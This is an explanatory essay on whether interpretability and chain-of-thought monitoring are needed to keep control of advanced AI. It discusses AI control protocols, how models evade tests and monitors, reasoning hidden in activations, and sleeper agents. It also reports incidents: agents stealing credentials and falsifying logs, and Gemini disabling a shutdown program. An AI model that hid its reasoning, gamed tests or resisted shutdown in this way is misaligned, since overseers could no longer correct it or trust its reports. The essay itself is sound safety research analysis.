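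One of AISI's measurements bears directly on the argument from hard tasks. The researchers had models answer competition mathematics problems without writing any steps, and rated each problem by how long a strong student would need. 凤凰网 reports that Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. Those times are estimates, and skill at mathematics is not the same as the ability to plan an attack. Still, a task that used to require written steps may no longer do so.

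AISI also found limits to this trend. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do such things in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

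### Models that reason without words

Astra's design may have contributed to the change. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that part of the network uses "recurrent depth", in which a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes each word. In the earlier example of a 100-layer model, running 20 of the layers five times would allow 180 steps per word instead of 100. The numbers passed round the loop, which researchers call "neuralese", are part of the model's reasoning, but the model doesn't write them out as text.

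Companies have a strong reason to use such designs. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones using 50% to 90% less computing power. Several experts told him they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors might go further until no readable reasoning was left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the position paper, called for an industry standard with precise technical specifications.

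Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also co-wrote the position paper, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". A study he co-wrote, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), partly supports this prediction. Some design changes improved reasoning without written steps, but so did making the underlying model better at predicting text. Training with rewards, and training on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over its reasoning. The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

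If that is right, a ban on looped designs would only slow the decline. But the evidence is indirect, since OpenAI measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what they write, not how much misbehaviour monitors miss. In separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, according to Inc. Russia's news summary of the study.

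### Can developers keep the reasoning readable?

Training a model against a monitor can teach it to conceal misbehaviour instead of avoiding it. OpenAI therefore tries to hide a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score its work during training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes how graders nevertheless saw the reasoning of some recent models. OpenAI's evidence suggested that this had done little damage, and Redwood Research mostly agreed in an outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

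OpenAI included the rule about graders in the training guidelines it proposed to other developers on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company also called for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear regulators rely on such arguments. OpenAI described them as an "aspirational north star" and admitted that AI developers would struggle to make theirs as rigorous. By 18 November it had introduced safety cases into its own process and was measuring monitorability during training and before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

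Developers who relied on written reasoning in a safety case would have to show more than that a monitor usually works. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that they would also have to establish that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing out its reasoning. AISI's mathematics results make this harder to assume. The relevant test would measure a model's dangerous abilities with the written steps switched off.

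Developers could also try to train monitorability back in. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. In symbols, it aims to increase

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

where H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning C. If a reader would otherwise have no idea whether a model was about to give a safe or an unsafe answer, reasoning that settled the matter would provide one bit of information. Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and monitoring improved in every case. The method uses no monitor during training, which should reduce the risk of teaching concealment. But it does put pressure on the reasoning,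 and text can predict what a model will do without revealing why. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a model as capable as Astra.

Using smaller models and letting them write more may make their reasoning easier to monitor. Inc. Russia mentions earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning and was easier to monitor. Longer reasoning takes more computing power and time, so a company that uses this method is at a disadvantage unless its rivals do the same.

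On 30 November OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that one suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. OpenAI's November study linked lower perplexity to better reasoning without written steps, so falling perplexity could warn developers that monitoring is likely to become harder.

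## Is understanding AI necessary for keeping control of it?

As models' written reasoning becomes less informative, people will have to read a model's activations to find out why it acts as it does. According to premise 4 of the control argument, they need to find out, because nobody can tell whether a system is safe, or correct it, without knowing how it works inside.

### Amodei's case for interpretability

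In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that nobody could stop AI progress, but that people could still influence the order in which things happened. He wanted interpretability to mature before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

He traces several dangers to the opacity of models. Developers can't predict harmful behaviour they didn't intend, so they struggle to rule it out. They have to find jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) one at a time, but if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block them all systematically. Opacity also hides evidence about the danger. Nobody could observe deceitful thoughts inside a model, so the debate about deception rested on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable.

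Amodei's case for interpretability is strongest for deception, because a deceptive system would behave well when people were checking. He compares interpretability to a test set, the examples that developers keep out of training so that they can measure a model fairly. Training may push a model to appear aligned when it isn't, so he wants a check that training hasn't touched. He advises developers to be very hesitant about training a model on the output of interpretability tools, and to avoid adjusting the training too often in response to what the tools find, since each adjustment leaks a little information about the test.

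His long-term goal is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very likely find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, such systems could exist for three to nine years before the scan did. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability, but even two years is less than the shortest gap.

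Amodei also expected that any "smoking gun" evidence of danger would most likely come from interpretability. The most striking evidence of 2026, which showed agents inventing people, stealing credentials and falsifying logs, came instead from network alerts and written records. This counts somewhat against premise 4, though the investigators at OpenAI found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, and a model that did try to hide might leave much less for them to find.

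### How strong is his claim?

People often confuse three claims about understanding AI. The weakest is that it helps us keep control, and a single fault found by reading activations is enough to prove that. A stronger claim is that it is the best way to keep control, and defending that means comparing it with what the same money and researchers could achieve elsewhere. The strongest is that it is the only way. Premise 4 depends on something close to the strongest claim, so anyone defending it has to explain why every alternative must fail.

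Amodei plainly claims that interpretability helps. He says the race between interpretability and AI capability isn't all-or-nothing, because each advance in interpretability makes problems easier to diagnose. He also calls interpretability arguably more important than the constant stream of new models, but he isn't comparing it with other safety methods there. In a footnote he denies that it is the only tool for reducing risk. But he also writes that to address the risks of misalignment people "will have to see inside AI models much more clearly".

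These statements are compatible, because interpretability could be one tool among several and still be indispensable. Sterilising instruments, for example, is only one of the ways a hospital protects patients, but it is still necessary. This seems the best reading of Amodei's position, at least for systems that might deceive. The position is weaker than the claim that interpretability is enough by itself, but still strong enough to support premise 4.

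Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind initially missed part of this distinction in a 2025 reply, where he set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. He later added a correction, apologising and saying that on closer reading Amodei hadn't explicitly made so strong a claim. Nanda said he used to believe it himself.

Amodei's later essays don't strengthen the claim. He published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that its proposed defences include training models on a written "constitution" of values, diagnosing their problems, monitoring them constantly, publishing the findings and passing laws. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. This was a large change from 2025, when he compared slowing the industry to stopping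 a freight train with your toe. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists interpretability, alongside alignment, testing and operational excellence, among the areas he thinks companies could give more resources if progress slowed.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* named three things that determine whether people lose control of a model: how carefully developers train it, how well people can look inside it, and whether developers are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei doesn't say whether careful training and restraint could make up for a limited ability to see inside the model. Restraint might partly depend on that ability, because developers can hold a model back when something looks wrong only if they have some way of noticing.

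### Is there a double standard?

Nanda's main objection is that people reject behavioural tests because they can't give certainty, but don't hold interpretability to the same standard. He agrees that faking thoughts seems much harder than faking answers. But current interpretability tools miss things, researchers have no known correct answers to check them against, and a clever model might learn to arrange its calculations so that the tools can't read them.

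He is most doubtful that anyone could prove a model free of deception. If researchers find a mechanism for deception, they have learned something important, but if they find none, they may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule deception out.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the scan. Suppose developers think there is a probability p that a model is deceptive, and that their scan catches a deceptive model with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the remaining probability is

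p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If the probability p that a model is deceptive is 20% before a scan, a clean result from a scan that catches 15% of deceptive models lowers it only to 17.5%. That detection rate is roughly the best per attempt in Anthropic's test with a planted objective. A clean result lowers the probability to 2.4% if the scan catches 90% of deceptive models, and to 0.25% if it catches 99%. The same formula applies to behavioural tests, and nobody knows the detection rate d for either method when the deception is real rather than planted. This supports Nanda's complaint about a double standard.

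He recommends using many imperfect methods together. If behavioural tests and scans each miss 30% of deceptive models, together they miss only 9%, provided that their failures are unrelated. If they fail on the same models, they still miss 30%. So even a mediocre method is worth having if it fails in different cases from the others, and interpretability may well fail in different cases because it doesn't judge a model by its answers. Amodei makes much the same point when he compares interpretability to a test set, so they disagree less than it first appears. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, interviewing Nanda in July 2025, summed up the hope as recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps.

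Multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate the chance that they all fail is safe when the failures are accidents. But a system that plans against its overseers would look for cases that every layer misses. The failures would then no longer be independent, and multiplying the rates would underestimate the risk.

Nanda also offers no reliable alternative for superintelligence. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Two independent methods that each caught 97% would meet that standard in theory, but he doubts that current approaches of any kind will. He thinks people can avoid building superintelligence, use weaker AI systems to find better methods, or build it anyway and accept the risk. His objection therefore gives reason to doubt that understanding will come in time, but it doesn't show that people could control a superintelligence without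 understanding it. He expects a mixture of methods to help a lot with less capable systems, which he thinks will be far easier to evaluate and control.

### Can a huge model have a short explanation?

A more basic objection is that the understanding Amodei wants may not exist. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott make this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. If so short a text could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

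Some researchers compare AI models with other complex systems. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and a driver often can't say why he chose one parking space over the one next to it. Short explanations also leave out exceptions, which matters for safety because systems often fail in unusual cases.

This is a good argument against a short text that could describe the whole model, but a safety question may have a short answer that leaves most of the model undescribed. An engineer can state a bridge's maximum load without describing every rivet. A short answer is harder to give when the question is whether a model will *ever* deceive anyone, because people then need to know about the exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott are therefore most persuasive on the question that Amodei most wants interpretability to answer.

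Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the record of interpretability research. Saliency maps, a once-popular method, highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a model. In 2020 researchers found that some of these maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months looking for the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that handled one task, but its explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded in May 2025 that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh now, since newer tools have found real faults, such as the badly translated training data behind Claude's Russian answers.

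They still want to examine models, but they favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that go with a quality such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. This requires people to read some internal states but not to know the whole mechanism. Natural language autoencoders are closer to this approach than to the one criticised in the article, because they also describe activations without tracing how the model computed them. So the objection defeats premise 4 if the premise requires a complete explanation of a model, but not if it requires only a reliable reading of the few internal states that matter for safety.

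### Medicines, animals and other people

People manage many things without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane and his colleagues explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and scientists still disagree about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Farmers handle bulls without knowing how a bull's brain works. Amodei himself cites economies and brain development as systems that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail.

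Medicines are the best of these comparisons, because regulators have a formal method for approving them. A trial compares patients who receive a drug with similar patients who don't. Its results are a good guide to how similar patients will respond later, but not to anything the trial left out. In the late 1950s companies sold thalidomide to pregnant women without adequately testing its effects on unborn children, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. Governments responded by requiring much better testing, without waiting to learn how the drug caused the harm. Researchers identified the main protein involved only in 2010.

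Unlike drugs in a trial, however, AI models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it knows it is being tested. If it recognised every test, it would pass however many we ran, and we would learn nothing about that 1%.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, but misbehaves in 1% of the situations it believes are real. If it recognised 90% of 10,000 tests, it would treat the other 1,000 as real, and its chance of getting through them all without misbehaving would be about 0.004% (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If it recognised 99.9%, only 10 tests would remain, and it would pass them all about 90% of the time. So realistic testing can be very effective against a model that is merely good at spotting tests, but usually fails against one that is nearly perfect at it. A model could also defeat the tests by behaving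 well whenever it was in any doubt, but it would then have to behave well in many real situations too.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Their software recognised the official test and ran the engine more cleanly until it ended. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, without needing to read the software. This worked because the software could recognise only the official procedure, whereas an advanced AI system might learn that people had begun to test it in a different way.

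Of these comparisons, only other people make elaborate plans against their supervisors. Banks can't read their employees' minds, so they require two signatures for large payments, limit who can reach the money and audit the accounts. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues applied the same thinking to AI in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write computer programs and assumed it would hide a flaw in them whenever it predicted the flaw would go undetected. A weaker, trusted model rated how suspicious each program was, and people inspected a small number of them. Some versions of this setup caught many more flaws than simpler safeguards did while keeping most of GPT-4's usefulness, and none required examining GPT-4's internal workings.

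This is probably the best counterexample to premise 4. It still depends on a simpler kind of knowledge, because the designers need to know what the untrusted model *can't* do, such as write a flaw that both the weaker model and a human inspector would overlook. They can test its abilities, provided the model doesn't deliberately do badly. But nobody could say with confidence what a system far more capable than its overseers can't do. Experience with medicines, animals and employees therefore gives good reason to think people can control some systems they don't understand, including some hostile ones, but it doesn't extend to superintelligence.

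### The split among interpretability researchers

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team now chooses problems for their importance to safety and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", testable tasks on today's models that stand in for those problems. The researchers use whatever method works, including methods that don't look inside the model. The next day, Nanda gave a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, in which he presented some of the case studies that had influenced him.

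In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when told to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behavior resembled the self-preservation that Omohundro predicted. Once the researchers stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied, and they never needed to read its activations.

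Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted the pattern associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Altering activations may disturb behaviour in other ways, so 8% isn't necessarily the true rate. Still, the behavioural tests alone had given a misleadingly good result, and correcting it required access to the model's internals, but not a full explanation of how the model works.

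Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), writing in a personal capacity. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and inspect its state, quickly exposes assumptions she didn't know she was making. Many pragmatic methods, he writes, "will definitely break at some point", and he argues that people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will keep working on future models, which may be very different.

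Gao points to progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words, to explain one simple behaviour of a small model. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500. His group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does this in new models trained to be easier to understand, not in existing ones. He hopes this work could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model with 117 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models have today. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding, and that full understanding may be impossible.

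One critic who replied to Gao thinks it is. To answer a question about a model with certainty, the critic argues, a person would need to know the whole model, because something hidden elsewhere in it could overturn the answer. If a well-supported but uncertain answer is enough, the critic sees little reason to call the project ambitious.

Other critics think the pragmatists have given up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that their research still takes the extra effort of working with activations, but has to outperform easier behavioural methods to survive. Work that teaches people something about a model without improving a score may then disappear. This criticism is somewhat unfair to Nanda's team, which counts a correct prediction about a model's behaviour, or the discovery of a planted objective, as progress. The team also wants part of the field to keep doing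 basic science.

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes a more serious objection. Researchers can easily build a probe for deception without understanding the model, but they then have to find out whether it detects deception in general or just something common to its examples. Tests on models trained to deceive, such as the sleeper agents, can't settle this, because deception that arose by itself might look different inside the model. To find out whether it does, researchers would need some of the understanding that the probe was supposed to make unnecessary.

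### Can proof replace understanding?

Mathematical proof might let people trust a machine they don't understand. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who wrote the early paper on AI drives, call it the only path to guaranteed safe and controlled AGI, a stronger claim than Amodei makes for interpretability. Under their proposal, people write down the requirements a system must meet, a powerful AI searches for a program and a proof that the program meets them, and a small, simple checker verifies the proof. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it takes genius, so people could safely accept a program from a much smarter AI that they neither understood nor trusted. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that won't run a program without a valid proof.

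A proof can cover more cases than any series of tests could. For example, a single unit that computes max(0, 2x − y + 0.5), where x and y are always between 0 and 1, can never output more than 2.5, because its output is largest when x = 1 and y = 0. This limit holds for infinitely many inputs, and proving it doesn't require knowing what the unit responds to.

It is harder to prove how larger networks behave. Suppose two units both compute max(0, x), with x between 0 and 1, and the network outputs the difference between them. The true output is always 0. But someone who works out the limits of each unit separately learns only that each lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1. She can prove the exact result only if she notices that the two units do the same thing. Over many layers, the limits can become too wide to be useful. Checking every input avoids this problem but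 takes far too long.

A practical proof about an AI system may itself require understanding the system. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved how accurate some very small models were at picking the largest of several numbers, and shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the models worked. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise expect to rely on automated interpretability, which would extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code that is easier to verify. Under this plan, someone or something would still have to understand the network, but people could check the result without understanding the network themselves.

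People also have to state what they want proved. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that a guarantee needs a model of the world, a precise specification of safety and a verifier. A proof that a program never unlocks a door doesn't rule out the program persuading a guard to open it. For now, proof looks most useful for the simple parts around an AI system, such as the software that controls its network access, where people can say exactly what must never happen.

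### Stating what nobody understands

Safety cases, which OpenAI has begun to use, could make this question more concrete. In the past, people who wrote a good safety case usually understood the system it described. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that this can no longer be assumed, because companies are in a hurry and AI tools can write a coherent document that nobody at the company really understands.

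Their remedy is to make the people responsible show what they understand. The decision-maker signs a statement covering the argument for safety, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. She must be able to explain each of these in her own words, say how the case for it would change if a piece of evidence turned out to be weak, and raise objections to it. Possible tests include defending the case without AI help and responding to a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI system. She may rely on experts for parts she can't follow, but must say why she trusts them.

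She also lists what she does not understand. For each item, she records how much of it she does understand and whether her decision depends on it. If her decision doesn't depend on it, Barrett and colleagues call the gap "felicitous ignorance" and she can proceed. If it does, she must close the gap, justify relying on someone else, or not make the decision.

This list lets us state premise 4 more precisely. Understanding an AI system becomes necessary when people give it enough freedom that they have to rely on its intentions. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because it runs on a sealed computer and could do no serious harm there even if it tried. The company needs evidence about the computer and about what the model is able to do, but it doesn't need to know how the model works. If the company instead argues that the model is safe because it will behave honestly when nobody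 is watching, its case depends on why the model behaves well, and good behaviour under observation doesn't establish that.

So far the method is mostly theoretical. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people, and on the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They devised tests of understanding but haven't yet checked whether these work on real decision-makers. They also found that AI developers don't currently give customers safety cases for their general-purpose models, so a real robotics company would have trouble completing its own. And they note that it may be useful to recognise when highly advanced AI can't be understood. If a safety case depends on explaining why a system behaves well, and the decision-maker recognises that nobody can explain it,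 they have a good reason not to approve the system.

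## Would understanding AI be enough to keep control of it?

If interpretability research succeeds, the person who decides whether to release a model might be able to read exactly what it is planning. If the plan is dangerous, she knows not to release the model, but she still doesn't have a safe one. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the French AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie points out that physicists understand atomic bombs thoroughly, yet the bombs are still a threat. He grants that nobody has claimed that understanding AI would be enough to make it safe. Understanding how the bombs worked did let engineers design them so that a fire or a fall wouldn't set off a nuclear explosion, but it didn't stop anyone from using one on purpose.

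### From diagnosis to repair

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers could detect a dangerous intention in an AI system and still not know how to build a system without it. An engineer who finds a faulty part in a machine she designed can redesign it. Developers can't do the same with a trained model's intention, because nobody designed it. They can train the model further until the alarming pattern disappears, but, as with training against a monitor, they may only teach it to hide the pattern. They can also start again from random weights, but the same kind of data and rewards will probably produce a similar model.

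Segerie doubts that researchers could even locate the fault, because the danger may not lie in any one part. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous model, or to one that is just good at recognising guns. A model's awareness of its own situation probably includes ordinary features for the date, the place and what its users need, and removing those would make the model worse at its job. Segerie also quotes Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, who points out that a model needn't be planning a betrayal now to commit one later. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so. Researchers who could read its current plans perfectly would then find nothing wrong, but the model might still seize power when it got the chance.

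Medical history suggests that diagnosis is still very useful, because researchers who know a disease's cause know where to look for a cure, though not how long the search will take. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked stomach ulcers to a bacterium, and doctors could then cure most ulcers with antibiotics. Linus Pauling and his colleagues traced sickle-cell disease to abnormal haemoglobin in 1949, but regulators did not approve a gene-editing treatment for it until 2023.

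Diagnosis has also guided repair in AI training. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment on robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how a model's performance would change if it had not been trained on a particular example. Roughly, these functions compare the direction in which the example pushed the model's weights with the direction that would have improved performance. The researchers identified the demonstrations that hurt performance, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

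This worked because the fault was in the data and because researchers can check whether a robot has done its task. Anthropic's repair of the model that answered in Russian was similar, since badly translated prompts caused the fault. A hidden intention might instead come from rewarding a model for finishing difficult tasks, which a company would want to keep doing, and nobody would have a simple test of whether the intention was gone. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. So developers can sometimes use a diagnosis to repair a model, but so far mostly for faults they could also recognise without looking inside it.

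### Concepts that people may not have

A person reading a model's plans also needs to be able to grasp what they are about. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether language models use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. If M is the set of distinctions a model uses, and H is the part of M that people can relate to concepts of their own, the remainder is

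X = M \ H

They call the members of X "xeno-representations". One invented example is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, to music that seems about to end but doesn't, and to a late step that changes a computer program's result. A person might label it "broken expectation", while the model used it for something more exact. If such a feature affected when the model obeyed instructions, safety tests could easily miss it, because testers look for things they can already name, such as deception or power-seeking.

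Their formal argument is about counting. Twenty units that can each be on or off have 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. Any way of sorting those states into "yes" and "no" is a possible distinction, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible distinctions, a number with more than 315,000 digits. There are only about 10^2000 texts of up to 1,000 characters written with 100 different symbols, so almost all the distinctions have no description of that length. If the number of states is infinite, some distinctions have no finite description at all.

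The same is true of 20 light switches, so the calculation shows that there is room for distinctions people can't describe, but not that a trained model uses any. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and call the existence of xeno-representations an open empirical question. They have a better argument, based on what they call a Fermi paradox, after the physicist who wondered why nobody had seen any aliens. Interpretability researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models, but many of their methods start from a human label or count as successful only if a person can name the result. The researchers might find familiar concepts even if a model also contained many unfamiliar ones.

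Pierucci and colleagues also suggest that people could work with a concept they can't name. Researchers could locate it, measure when it is active, and strengthen or remove it to see what changes, much as doctors can use a marker in the blood without knowing what it does. This would give people some control, but they would know only what the concept does in the situations they had tried. An auditor who wants to know what it will do elsewhere would again have to rely on behavioural tests.

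Even familiar concepts may describe a model badly. Anthropic first explained Claude Mythos 5's break-ins partly by saying that the model believed it was in a simulation. According to Pierucci and colleagues, the company later found that making it clearer that the environment was real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic now warns against inferring what Claude believed from its chain of thought alone. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that a xeno-representation was involved, but the case shows that an easily understood explanation can still be wrong.

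### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Researchers have used chess to test whether people can learn concepts from a machine that plays better than they do. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

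They represented a concept as a direction v in the activations. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the one it preferred with one it considered worse. They looked for a v with few non-zero entries that satisfied

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse continuation. Such a direction represents something the better plan has more of. For things that a good plan avoids, they reversed the inequality.

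Many of these directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving a concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the directions. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games, which left about 1.7% of the original set.

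Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and then attempted new ones. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
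| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop somewhere else, so that Black would push a pawn to chase it away, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen and still come out ahead.

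Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. The four grandmasters who took part may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers checked for a similar effect in the early version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from the selected positions than from random ones. They did not make this comparison for the grandmasters.

The result still counts against Segerie, who doubted in 2023 that people could gain radically new knowledge from a network's internals. He cited *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), in which McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked only for concepts that people already had. But he was partly right about how people learn from machines. The grandmasters learned by watching AlphaZero's moves, as Go players do with Go programs, though the researchers used the activations to help choose which moves to show them.

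The concept gap also looks smaller given McGrath and colleagues' finding that AlphaZero developed many human chess concepts without ever seeing a human game. Language models learn mostly from what people write, so they should share even more of our concepts. But neither study shows that people can learn every concept a machine has. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that a weaker AI could learn, and some of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the new puzzles. An overseer who failed to follow half of a system's plans would not have much control over it.

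Mathematicians recently had to do something similar with less preparation. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points on a plane. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that on the same day, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it in terms their colleagues could follow. They could do this because specialists in the relevant mathematics already existed. Park makes the same point about the small network that learned clock arithmetic, which researchers could decode only because they recognised the mathematics it had found. People may therefore be able to understand machine discoveries in unfamiliar areas, but doing so takes experts and time, and a company about to release a model may not have either.

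### When a company knows and goes ahead

A company may fully understand a warning and still proceed. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was meant to prevent this. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that omits this pledge.

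The main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning may be correct for any one developer, but every competitor can use it, so it could keep all of them going even if each would rather stop.

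Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the change gives another reason, which bears more directly on understanding. It describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials end, more powerful models are available. Anthropic says that it took precautions anyway, but that its uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

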